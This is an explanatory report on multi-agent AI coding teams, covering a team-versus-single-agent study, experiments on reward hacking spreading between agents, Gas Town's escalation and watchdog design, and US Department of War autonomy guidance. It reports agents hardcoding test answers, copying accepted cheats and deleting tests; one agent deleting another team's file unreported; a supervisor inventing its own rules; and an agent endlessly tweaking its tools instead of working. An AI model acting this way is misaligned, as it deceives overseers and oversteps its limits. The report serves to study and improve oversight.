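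A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while a second reads the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, without waiting for one another. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide this way. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall in three turns. In a coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked which materials were available, and a third did the crafting, although all of them could already see the materials.

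Each step in such a task depends on the result of the last, so extra agents mostly wait. A single agent can also see its whole history, while a team has to summarise what it has learned in messages that leave things out, so its agents may act on different understandings of the situation. The online shop would have the same problems if it gave its discount fault to three agents, one to reproduce it, one to find the cause and one to repair it, because the third would need most of what the first two had found out.

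Kim and colleagues also partly blame the computing budget. They meant to give teams and single agents equal budgets, so messages between agents used tokens that could have gone into the task. But coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents and had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which suggests that they used about three times as many tokens. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

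The results for software repair fell in between. On a version of SWE-bench, single agents succeeded 52.2% of the time, hybrid teams 51.1%, coordinated teams 50.6% and independent teams 44.4%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 of the repairs, which leaves each result uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the smaller losses may be due to chance. The results provide no evidence that a team helps with one self-contained repair. Little can be inferred from them about Cursor's project, because a whole browser or compiler has many more parts that agents can work on separately, and the largest team in the study had nine agents.

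The paper also proposes a rule against using a team when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly sorted 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but the averages show clear exceptions. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and debating teams did slightly better, at 66.4%. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and adding a coordinator lowered this to 27.8%.

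The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than the paper suggests. The effect that passes the paper's strictest test is that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, which would be true whether or not extra agents caused harm. The effect that measures the harm is only suggestive after Kim and colleagues correct for testing many effects at once. Asking whether the task divides into separate parts seems a better first step than asking how well one agent does alone. The 45% figure is still a fair reason to try a single agent first, since doing so takes few resources.

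### How mistakes pass from one agent to another

The last column of the table gives the study's most quoted numbers, an error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the tokens in the logs, rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues found that error amplification had no significant effect in predicting a team's success after they accounted for other features of the team.

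Coordinated teams failed on 53.7% of tasks and debating teams on 52.3%, so the study supports having some agent compare the workers' results, but doesn't show that it has to be a central coordinator. The independent teams were also an extreme case, because the system simply joined their answers together, and few companies would merge the work of several agents without running tests.

The coordinator also wasn't an independent reviewer, because it had divided up the task itself. If it misread the goal, it would pass the mistake to every worker and then check their results against the same misreading. Kim and colleagues didn't test a team with a separate reviewer. Cursor's use of several reviewers with different information is a sensible response, but neither source measures how much it helps in a controlled comparison.

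One smaller result concerns which role to give the stronger model. In coordinated teams on a web-research benchmark, strong workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a strong coordinator in all three companies' model families. Cursor did the opposite when it rebuilt SQLite, using expensive models as planners and cheaper ones as workers, and saved a great deal of money. The tasks probably explain the difference. Workers searching the web have to judge what they find, whereas workers have less to judge when a planner has already settled the program's design.

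### Cheating alone and in company

Unlike the honest mistakes described so far, reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading of its work. For example, if a test for the online shop expects a price of €90 after a discount, an agent could write code that recognises the test's input and returns 90 without calculating anything.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks when shortcuts are available. In early December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also counts agents that cross a boundary to finish a job. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted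 a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

Such rates depend heavily on the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tried five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. A low rate for a single agent may also not hold in a team. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group.

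*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and predictions of each were recorded before it began. Every agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, while an honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

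In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record usually labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Vaid could change one part of the record at a time and compare how many agents cheated.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the ban was still in place. An operator who describes an approval gate to an agent may therefore also be telling it what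 kind of cheating will pass.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with several models, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, the largest increase, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of model clearly matters, but one good result isn't enough to show which company's models are safer in teams. In another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

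Vaid reaches the total of 20,111 agents by counting an agent again in each round. About 80% of that total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 94% describes that model best. The results apply when a test is wrong or a task is impossible, but most tasks in a working team have an honest solution. This is another reason to make tests nearly perfect, as Carlini insists.

### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

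Agents copied a cheat far less often when the record didn't show it as accepted, but many still copied it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. First, an accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their decision. Second, agents could learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. Every honest solution failed it, so a teammate's cheat might be the only passing code an agent had seen. Rejecting a cheat removes the apparent permission, but agents can still see how the cheat worked.

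Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with a reviewer agent. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat didn't protect the next worker, because the code stayed where that worker could read it. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, so a separate role was enough to catch cheats, at least when they were as recognisable as these.

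It is less clear how much harm the rejected code did. Vaid doesn't describe a comparison group in this experiment that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In other experiments, the cheating rate among agents with an empty record ranged from zero to 44%, depending partly on what they knew about acceptance. The experiments that changed only the label, or only the presence of a cheat, are better evidence that seeing a cheat matters.

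The obvious remedy is to keep rejected work out of the shared record, but Vaid didn't test this and leaves it for future research. Vaid also recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Both measures would give teammates less to learn from, and an honest failed attempt can be useful. A short explanation of why the attempt failed, without the code, might keep some of that benefit.

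Warnings from other agents reduced cheating if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect; 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

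### From neighbour to neighbour

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The other 191 were free to do either.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, the share of agents cheating had reached 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% in networks where they posted warnings. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems that Vaid used. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid's experiment shows that cheating can spread widely from a single agent, but not how often it would.

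Cursor's workers are isolated from each other, so a cheat can't spread between them in this way. It could still spread through the merged code they all build on or the shared notes they receive.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks, mostly within a single session. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This favours giving each worker one task and then starting a new session, as Carlini's team did. However, the notes passed through only one handover, so a mistaken entry in a permanent team memory could do more damage.

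Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but teams can also come up with one themselves. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions to the remaining problems then spread through a shared library within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers, filed complaints and refused to go on with the task. Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the spread, and suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse the acceptance of a solution. That power would need limits, because a mistaken or misled agent could use it to throw out good work.

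## Gas Town: escalation in a team of twenty to thirty agents

An escalation path should take complaints, such as those about the fake solutions at Google DeepMind, to someone who can act on them. In Cursor's browser project, the path ended at another agent, the root planner. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, built Gas Town, where the path can end at a person.

Yegge released Gas Town as open-source software in January 2026. It coordinates coding agents from several companies, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The introduction to version 1.0 (2026) describes running 4 to 10 agents as chaotic without such a system, and running 20 to 30 as comfortable with it.

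### Jobs and limits

Gas Town fixes the roles in advance and gives each an invented name. At the start of every session, the program sends the agent a description of its role, and the operator can add instructions.

| Name | Job | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The human operator, who sets goals and settles what the agents can't | None |
| Mayor | Coordinator, which splits goals into tasks, assigns them and talks to the human | Writes no code |
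| Deacon | Supervisor across all projects, which checks on the Witnesses | Leaves project work to the workers |
| Witness | Monitor for the workers on one project | Doesn't interrupt a worker that is making progress, do its task or hold up its finished work |
| Refinery | Merge queue for one project, which tests finished work and adds it to the main branch | Doesn't merge work that fails the tests |
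| Polecat | Worker, which does one task on its own branch | Never pushes to the main branch |

Most of these limits come from Gas Town's *Agent Management Commands* and the project's other documents. The Mayor's limit comes from *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, a January review by Maggie Appleton, who works at GitHub. She describes the Mayor as an agent that talks to the human and hands out tasks.

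Crew, long-lived workers that a human directs, are exempt from the ban and push straight to the main branch. No Witness monitors them. Gas Town's overview of the roles recommends them for exploratory work and tasks that need human judgement, so the least supervised agents may get work that is especially hard to predict.

Many of the limits depend on the agents following instructions. Gas Town's *Witness AT Team Lead* (2026) describes a plan to use technical controls to restrict the Witness to coordination, but no code for it existed in February 2026. A worker's finishing command pushes its branch and puts the change in the merge queue, so a worker that follows instructions does not change the main branch directly. An operator who wants a firmer limit can protect the main branch and give only the Refinery a credential that can change it.

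Workers start assigned tasks without waiting for confirmation, and the Refinery merges a change once it passes the tests. No human has to approve either step. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the operator is closest to a level 5 observer, although agents can also ask for help as they would at level 4. The operator therefore depends heavily on the agents to report the right problems.

### Records that survive a restart

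Gas Town calls each record of work a bead. A bead resembles a GitHub issue, with an ID, a description, a status and the name of the agent responsible. Agents' identities and escalations are also beads. The program keeps beads in a database outside the agents' sessions, so they survive if a session crashes.

Sessions are therefore disposable. As a session approaches the limit on how much text its model can take in, the agent writes a message to its successor and the program replaces the session. Gas Town's command reference calls this session cycling. The agent in the new session reads its role, its task and the message, then continues the work. It can also reopen the old session to ask about unfinished work.

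*Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a review by a developer building a similar system, tentatively identifies the shared database as a single point of failure. Gas Town checks the database server every three minutes and restarts it after a crash. Until the server is running again, an agent can't properly report the failure, because filing an escalation starts with writing a record to that database.

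### How a blocked task reaches a person

Suppose a worker is repairing the online shop's discount fault, and the issue doesn't say whether customers may combine two discount codes. An earlier version of Gas Town's escalation protocol shows what the worker should do:

1. The worker adds the question to the task's record, with the possible answers and some context.
2. It files an escalation with a severity, in this case medium. Gas Town creates a separate record of the escalation, which includes its source and whether a human has acknowledged it.
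3. The worker ends its session with the status "escalated", so it doesn't use tokens while it waits.
4. The Deacon receives the escalation. If it can answer, it updates the task and sends it back to a worker. Otherwise it forwards the escalation to the Mayor, which has the same choice.
5. If the Mayor can't answer either, it forwards the question to the human, who writes the decision in the record and reassigns the task.
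6. A worker reads the decision and continues.

An escalation's severity determines who gets a message at the start. Under Gas Town's current protocol, a medium one goes to the Mayor's mailbox. For a high one, the human also gets an email, and for a critical one, a text message as well. The human can therefore hear about an urgent problem while the Deacon and the Mayor are still trying to solve it.

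Under the protocol, agents should escalate security problems, system errors, unclear requirements, design decisions and merge conflicts they can't resolve. They should also escalate when stuck in a loop. They should not escalate temporary failures that the system will retry, or questions they can answer from the material they already have.

This spares the human many small questions, but it relies on the agents' judgement twice. The blocked worker chooses the severity, so if it finds an exposed password and marks the problem as medium, the human gets no immediate email. The Deacon and the Mayor then decide whether they can answer. The Mayor might guess that discounts combine and send the worker back to its task, even though the shop's owner would have said no. The earlier protocol had an emergency category that went straight to the human, but the current one lists routing by category as a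 future feature. For now, the agent has to address the human explicitly or choose a high enough severity.

### When nobody answers

At first, agents sent their problems to the Mayor. Gas Town's *Escalation System Design* (2026), written on 11 January, explains why this failed. The Mayor easily fell behind, urgent messages looked like all the others, and the system didn't track which ones had gone unanswered.

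Under the new design, someone has to acknowledge an escalation within four hours. If nobody does, the Deacon's next check raises the severity by one level and sends the messages for that level. Suppose the worker files its medium-severity question at 9 a.m. Soon after 1 p.m., the severity rises to high and the operator gets an email. If there is still no response, it rises to critical and the operator gets a text. By default, Gas Town raises an escalation at most twice, so it doesn't raise this one again.

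The check looks for any unacknowledged record more than four hours old, with no stated rule for restarting the clock after the first increase in severity. Read literally, this means the text message could follow the email at the next check. If the clock does restart, the text comes at about 5 p.m., and the same question filed at 6 p.m. would send a text at 2 a.m., because the severity rises with the wait even if the problem is no more serious.

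Acknowledging an escalation stops the increases even if the problem isn't solved. An operator can acknowledge it with the note "Investigating", forget about it and get no further reminder. The record has a label for whether a human has acknowledged the escalation, but the design's acknowledgement steps don't include checking who ran the command. An agent that can use the same program might therefore acknowledge an escalation meant for a person and stop the reminders.

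The messages may also never reach the operator. Under the design, email and text alerts could begin as placeholders that only wrote a warning to a log. The current protocol has settings for a mail server and a text-message service, but they are blank by default, as are the operator's contact details. An operator who installs Gas Town without filling these in has to look for escalations on screen. A sensible first test would be to file a fake critical escalation and check whether an alert arrives on the operator's phone.

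### A chain of watchdogs

A frozen agent can't escalate anything, so Gas Town also has agents that check on other agents. Each Witness looks for stuck workers on its project, and the Deacon looks for stuck Witnesses. If a Witness doesn't respond for five cycles, the Deacon files a high-severity escalation.

The Deacon can freeze too, and it can't detect this itself. Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure* describes how an ordinary program, the daemon, runs a check called a heartbeat every three minutes. At each heartbeat, the daemon starts Boot, a short-lived agent whose only job is to decide whether the Deacon needs attention.

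Boot checks whether the Deacon's session is running, what is on its screen, whether it has unread mail and when it last recorded activity. If the last recorded activity was less than five minutes ago, Boot does nothing. Between five and 15 minutes, it sends a reminder if there is unread mail. After 15 minutes, it tries to wake the Deacon. If the session has died, the daemon starts a new one. A Deacon with no mail that freezes just after recording activity could therefore go about 18 minutes before Boot tries to wake it. During that time nobody checks for unanswered escalations, because that is also the Deacon's job.

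Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* gives the reasons for using an agent here. An ordinary program can tell that a session exists, but not whether its agent is stuck or working on a long answer. Keeping the Deacon awake all the time would use tokens even when there was nothing to do. This is a reasonable case for having a model read the screen, but Boot's decision rules use only times, unread mail and whether a session is alive. An ordinary program can apply those rules, and one does much the same in Gas Town's backup mode.

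An ordinary program, rather than an agent, ends unresponsive sessions. The program asks the agent to reply "ALIVE" and waits one minute, then two, then four. If seven minutes pass without a reply, it ends the session. An agent in the middle of a long command might lose its session, but its task record survives and a new session can continue the task. The check is less useful when an agent replies promptly but is doing the wrong thing.

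The operator can see the same information in Gas Town's "problems view", which groups agents by state because a stuck agent is hard to spot in a stream of events from 20 to 50 agents. "Working" agents are progressing normally, "stalled" agents have slowed down, "idle" agents have no task, and "zombie" agents have sessions that have died. A "GUPP violation" means that an agent has made no progress on its task for a long time. The 

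name comes from Yegge's rule that an agent with a task must get on with it.

Pressing *n* sends the selected agent a reminder, and *h* moves its work to a fresh session. Other commands let the operator list escalations, pause task assignment, stop a session or delete a worker and its branch. These commands are useful when an agent has stopped, but an agent that is writing the wrong discount rule appears as "working", so the operator has no reason to select it.

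### Eight changes in the merge queue

The Witness had become a bottleneck, like Cursor's integrator. Gas Town's *Polecat Self-Managed Completion* (2026) explains that workers had to wait for the Witness to process their finished tasks, and that it could run only one round of checks at a time. Workers now finish without its approval, but all finished work on a project still goes through one Refinery, so the Refinery's speed matters.

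If it tests eight changes one at a time, it needs eight test runs. The architecture page for Gas Town describes a faster method. The Refinery stacks the changes in order, so that each version of the program contains all the earlier changes, and tests only the last version. If that passes, it can merge all eight after one run. If it fails, the Refinery repeatedly tests the midpoint of the part that must contain the fault, a method called bisection. Suppose the third change is faulty:

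| Test run | Changes included | Result | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Fails | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Fails | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | Passes | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | Fails | 3 |

The Refinery finds the fault in four runs. It can then merge the first two changes, but it hasn't yet tested changes 4 to 8 without the third. One more run covers them, for a total of five instead of eight. Batching saves more runs when most batches are sound. If one batch in four contains a single fault like this one, 32 changes take eight runs instead of 32. But two faults in the same batch can require nine runs, one more than testing each change separately.

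Bisection also works only if the same code always gives the same result. If a test sometimes fails at random, the Refinery may blame a change that has nothing wrong with it. When a change conflicts with newer code, the Refinery assigns a new worker to redo the task, because the original worker is gone.

Gas Town's documents conflict on how much of this works. The introduction to version 1.0 presents batching and bisection as existing features, but the architecture page lists them as blocked by an unfinished earlier step. Appleton described a Refinery that handled one change at a time. The run counts therefore show what the design could save, and may not match a given installation's behavior.

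Tests also can't settle whether changes make sense together. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Julien Danjou, who builds merge queues for a living, defends them against Yegge's later decision to drop his. But he concedes that three agents can each write something defensible and still contradict each other. The queue then has no single faulty change to find, and a reviewer has to notice the contradiction.

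### What users and critics found

The evidence on how Gas Town performs consists of users' reports and outside reviews. None of them measured how many escalations reached a person, how long the answers took or how often the watchdogs were right. Appleton had tried the system only lightly, and Steve Klabnik, whose review is also from January, hadn't used it at all.

Cost is the most common complaint. Appleton guesses that Yegge was spending $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and quotes his description of the system as "expensive as hell". She thinks companies would pay $1,000 to $3,000 a month for a better version, or 10% to 30% of a $120,000 salary, if it made a senior developer two or three times as fast, but nobody has shown that it does. At $5,000 a month, the system would cost half that salary.

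Some of the expense comes from the design. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* points out that Gas Town leaves almost every decision to a model, so even routine supervision uses tokens, and that the number of supervising agents seems to grow with the number of workers. It suggests cheaper models for simple jobs such as sending reminders. One user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had Gas Town build a simple to-do app and complained of a huge waste of tokens. But the app worked after effectively one prompt, and most of the user's interventions dealt with Gas Town's own bugs. Another user there tried the system without using up a Claude subscription's allowance.

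Gas Town also lost work, fixed the same bugs several times and had to redo missing designs, according to Appleton. One user in Hacker News' *Welcome to Gas Town*, who spent about 15 hours with the system, described such losses as part of Yegge's approach but liked the division of roles and enjoyed the speed. Losing some work for the sake of speed may be acceptable in an experiment whose code is easy to replace. The losses also show that keeping task records doesn't guarantee that agents will find and use them.

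A more serious concern is that agents run with permission prompts turned off. Coding tools normally ask a person before running risky commands, but Gas Town's built-in setting for Copilot skips these prompts with an option called "yolo". The user who built the to-do app called this "dangerous permissions mode" and ran the system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agents from the real one. With 25 agents, this sandbox is more practical than answering every prompt, but it can't protect an outside system if the agents have a credential for it.

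The supervisors are language models too and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the workers. Appleton quotes a user who found that the Witness regularly forgot to check things and the Deacon made up its own rules. Klabnik's *How to think about Gas Town* traces the design to Erlang, a programming language known for reliable systems in which supervisors restart processes that crash. That precedent is sound for agents that freeze, but *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* argues that agents more typically fail by using the wrong tool and producing a plausible, incorrect result. Restarting an agent can't fix this if nothing has noticed the mistake.

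The tests in the merge queue might catch it, but a commenter in Hacker News' *Stevey's Birthday Blog* (2026) objects that agents often change or delete tests instead of fixing the code. Gas Town would be safer if workers couldn't edit the tests their work must pass before the Refinery accepts it. Klabnik calls the system "aggressively not rigorous", though he considers that a valid choice for an experiment. Yegge repeatedly warned people not to use Gas Town, and said, "I've never seen the code, and I never care to."

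### Design as the bottleneck

Appleton's main argument is that once agents can write code quickly, progress depends on how fast the person directing them can decide what to build, how its parts should fit together and what to do first. Adding agents doesn't speed up those decisions, and makes it easier to build a great deal before anyone has thought it through. Yegge partly agrees, saying that keeping the agents supplied with work takes a lot of design and planning.

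Appleton's example is Gas Town itself, which Yegge built in 17 days, with 75,000 lines of code and 2,000 commits. He added parts whenever something didn't work. Appleton blames this for the system's many overlapping concepts, and she heard from people who found it hard to use. One project can't prove her general argument, but this one shows that coding can get ahead of design.

Escalation doesn't remove this bottleneck. If 25 workers each finish four tasks a day, and one task in ten raises a question that the operator ought to answer, the operator faces ten decisions a day, many of them about code they have never read. A good escalation system can put these decisions in order and keep them from getting lost, but it can reduce their number only if the Mayor makes some of them. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on how many decisions that person wants to make themselves.

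Appleton goes further and says that agents can't make such decisions for people, because these decisions require human taste and context. This seems too strong, since an agent could choose a sensible rule for combining discounts. The shop's owner may still want to choose the rule, and can do so only if the question reaches them before the code goes live.

### From Gas Town to Gas City

Gas Town reached version 1.0 in April 2026. In *Steve's Press*, Yegge lists an article about the general release in May of a hosted version run by a company called Kilo. By then he had switched all his own work to Gas City, a broader open-source framework for building custom teams of agents, as he notes in *Welcome to Gas City* (2026). He was also starting to build teams that run around the clock to deploy and administer software, where mistakes can affect its users.

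In August, Yegge admitted that he had only used Gas Town to build Gas Town itself. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that it worked "brilliantly" with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 but failed with Opus 4.7. The newer model always found two more things to adjust in Gas Town and never started the real work. Yegge mentions other problems but calls this one the final straw. Cursor had similar trouble when a new model followed its prompts too literally. Gas Town's watchdogs were poorly suited to this failure, because an agent that keeps improving its own tools is neither frozen nor silent, and it may never recognize a problem to escalate.

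## The US Department of War's rules for agents in software teams

Gas Town merges a worker's code once it passes the tests, without human approval. The US Department of War allows that much autonomy only as an exception, with an executive's permission. Its rules are in *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, one of a series of guides for the department's software teams and the contractors who work with them.

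According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the department's chief information officer leads the series, and the documents are "evolving guidance". The guide mostly makes recommendations and sets no penalty for ignoring them. It assumes that a team's AI tools already have the security authorisation that the department's binding rules require. As of May 2026, a working group was considering whether to restructure the guide's scale of autonomy to better suit agents that work unattended. Meanwhile, the guide calls the scale suitable for adoption.

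### A level for each task

The scale has six levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the human does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Suggest | Give advice, without editing files or running commands | Reads the advice and decides | Exploring unfamiliar code |
| 1. Draft | Write text, code or plans | Reviews the draft and makes the changes by hand | Writing test cases (level 1 or 2) |
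| 2. Propose changes | Produce a proposed change and a test plan | Reviews both, then applies or rejects the change | Writing documentation |
| 3. Bounded execution | Run commands in a closed-off environment | Monitors the work, reviews the results and can roll them back | Running automated tests |
| 4. Create a pull request | Open a pull request with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews the request and decides whether to merge it | Routine updates to code libraries |
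| 5. Autonomous merge or deployment | Merge and deploy changes | Monitors the system and handles exceptions | Not recommended for most environments |

The guide recommends that most teams start at level 1 or 2. It allows level 4 at most for deployment to production, so an agent can prepare a release but a human must authorise it. Gas Town's Refinery and the workers on Cursor's browser, which merged their own changes, would both be at level 5.

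Each task gets its own level because one agent can do both safe and dangerous work in the same session. In the guide's example, a developer uses level 0 for sensitive changes to the structure of existing code and level 2 for routine tests. The online shop might let an agent update its date-formatting library at level 4 but only give advice about the payment code. A single level for the agent would be too strict for the library or too loose for the payment code. The guide also says someone should choose the level explicitly, because otherwise the agent can do whatever its tool allows by default. A companion guide from the US Department of War applies the same approach to whole organisations, which can use simple assistants for sensitive code while coordinated agents run their delivery pipelines.

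The levels overlap and don't form a single ordered scale. At levels 2 and 4, a human decides on a proposed change, applying it directly at level 2 and merging the agent's pull request at level 4. Level 3 concerns where the agent can run commands, so an agent that runs tests in a sandbox and then opens a pull request is using levels 3 and 4 together. The working group therefore has good reason to reconsider the scale.

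The department separately grades systems by the sensitivity of their data, using impact levels that run from 2, for public and other low-risk information, to 6, for information classified up to Secret. The guide tells teams working on systems above impact level 2 to stay at autonomy level 0 or 1 until they have tested their controls on the kinds of data they handle. At these autonomy levels, a person makes every change by hand, so an agent's mistake can't damage the system unless that person copies it. Code must meet the rules of the system where it will run, even if the team writes it on a less sensitive one.

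A low autonomy level does little to protect the data an agent reads. A developer can still expose a secret file by pasting it into an outside company's chatbot, even if the chatbot only gives advice. The guide places web chat tools at levels 0 and 1 but lists data exposure among their main risks. It therefore has separate rules about which tools a team may use and what data the team may give them.

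### Persona files and the Validator

A team puts an agent's standing instructions in a persona file, which should describe the agent's role, its constraints, its output format, the conditions for escalating a problem and the rules for handling data. The guide recommends "you must not" over "try to avoid", because vague wording leads to inconsistent behaviour. Teams keep the file under version control, so they can see who changed a rule and restore the old one.

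The online shop might write this file for an agent that plans tests of its discount function at level 2. The last column, which isn't part of the file, lists what could enforce each rule if the agent ignored the text.

| Part | Text in the file | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You plan and write tests for the discount function. You do not change the function. | Write access to the test folder only |
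| Constraints | You must not run commands, merge code or open a pull request. | No tools or credentials for these actions |
| Output format | Return the proposed tests and a list of the discount rules that each one covers. | A program that rejects a proposal with no list |
| Escalation | If the written rules do not settle what a customer should pay, stop and ask the pricing manager. | Nothing, if the agent doesn't notice the gap |
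| Data | You must not use real customers' names, email addresses or orders. | No access to the customer database, and an automatic scan for email addresses |

Suppose the agent proposes nine tests and reports that they cover all six of the shop's discount rules. The proposal goes first to the Validator, an agent that checks other agents' output before a human sees it. The Validator finds a real customer's email address in one test and sends the proposal back for correction. It also flags a test of the login page as outside the agent's role, and checks the coverage report against the tests. The developer receives the corrected proposal with the Validator's notes, drops the login test and applies the other eight. The department's own example goes through the same steps, with a Validator that looks for passwords and network addresses.

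The developer still has to check the prices, because the report can match the tests perfectly even when a test is wrong. For example, a test might expect a customer to pay €80 when the shop's owner wants €90. The guide suggests other measures of AI-written tests, such as how often they refer to functions that don't exist and whether they catch faults deliberately added to the code. Ordinary programs can calculate these measures, so they don't depend on the Validator's judgement.

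The guide calls persona files the primary mechanism for turning decisions about autonomy into "enforceable agent behavior". This claim seems too strong, because a model receives the file as text and may not follow it. The rest of the guide is more cautious. It also calls for a Validator and automatic scans, and says teams should limit an agent's access as they would for any automated account.

Its example of a precise rule shows why the scans matter. The rule tells an agent to replace every IP address (the number that identifies a computer on a network) and defines the pattern to look for as four groups of one to three digits separated by dots. A model may miss a match that a short program would catch every time. The pattern also misses newer IP addresses, which use letters and colons, so precise wording doesn't guarantee that a rule covers everything it should.

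The guide tells teams to test their rules by planting fake secrets in an agent's material and checking whether they appear in its output. This is useful, but an agent that leaks nothing in 100 such tests could still have a true leak rate of about 3%. Teams should also repeat the tests when they change models, given how differently GPT-5.6 Sol responded to Cursor's prompts.

Persona files are also a target for attackers, since anyone who can edit one can redirect the agent. The guide recommends checking where each file came from and restricting who can change it, and that restriction should also apply to the agents.

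### Who answers for a team's work

For teams of agents, the guide shifts the human's attention from individual actions to results. It distinguishes orchestrated teams, in which a planner called the Orchestrator directs the other agents, from emergent teams, in which the agents organise themselves, as Carlini's did for much of the compiler project. The guide recommends orchestrated teams, at levels 3 and 4. It reserves emergent teams for organisations with experience of governing such teams, partly because interacting agents can behave in ways nobody designed.

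The human becomes a team lead and turns a goal into success criteria and boundaries before the work starts. The lead reviews the Orchestrator's plan, decides the questions that agents escalate and judges the result. The Orchestrator's file specifies which tasks it may assign and when it must ask. The Orchestrator must also produce a readable summary, and the system must log every action and the goal behind it. The guide treats leading a team as a distinct skill, which includes noticing when agents are repeating steps without making progress and deciding when to give them more or less freedom.

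The guide also holds the human who approves AI-generated work accountable for it. Whether this is fair depends on what the approver can know. Suppose the shop's lead asks a team to fix the discount fault, and requires that no order receives the discount twice and that all existing tests pass. The team returns a pull request that meets both conditions, and the lead approves it. But one agent had copied customers' orders to an outside service to test the fix, and nothing in the pull request showed this.

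The lead could have found it in the logs, but reading every entry would bring back the step-by-step review that the guide is meant to avoid. It would be better to deny the agents access to outside services, so that the lead doesn't have to watch for this. Judging by results works for faults visible in the result, but data leaks and deletions during the work need limits that apply while the agents are running.

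The lead also needs evidence from outside the team. An Orchestrator that misunderstands the goal may write a convincing summary of the wrong work, and agents that can see the success criteria may cheat to meet them, as they did in Vaid's experiments. In the guide's example, a technical lead gives a team a feature to build, and the Orchestrator later flags one security problem. The guide says the lead only had to set the goal and make one decision. This omits the review of the Orchestrator's plan, which the guide requires elsewhere, and any checking the lead did before approving the pull request. If the lead spent no time on these steps, it would be hard to call the approval informed.

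At levels 3 and 4, the two principles can work together if permissions prevent serious harm during the run and the approver has the time and evidence to refuse. At level 5, nobody approves individual changes, so the accountability rule doesn't identify who is accountable. The executive who authorised level 5 seems the natural choice, but the guide doesn't say so.

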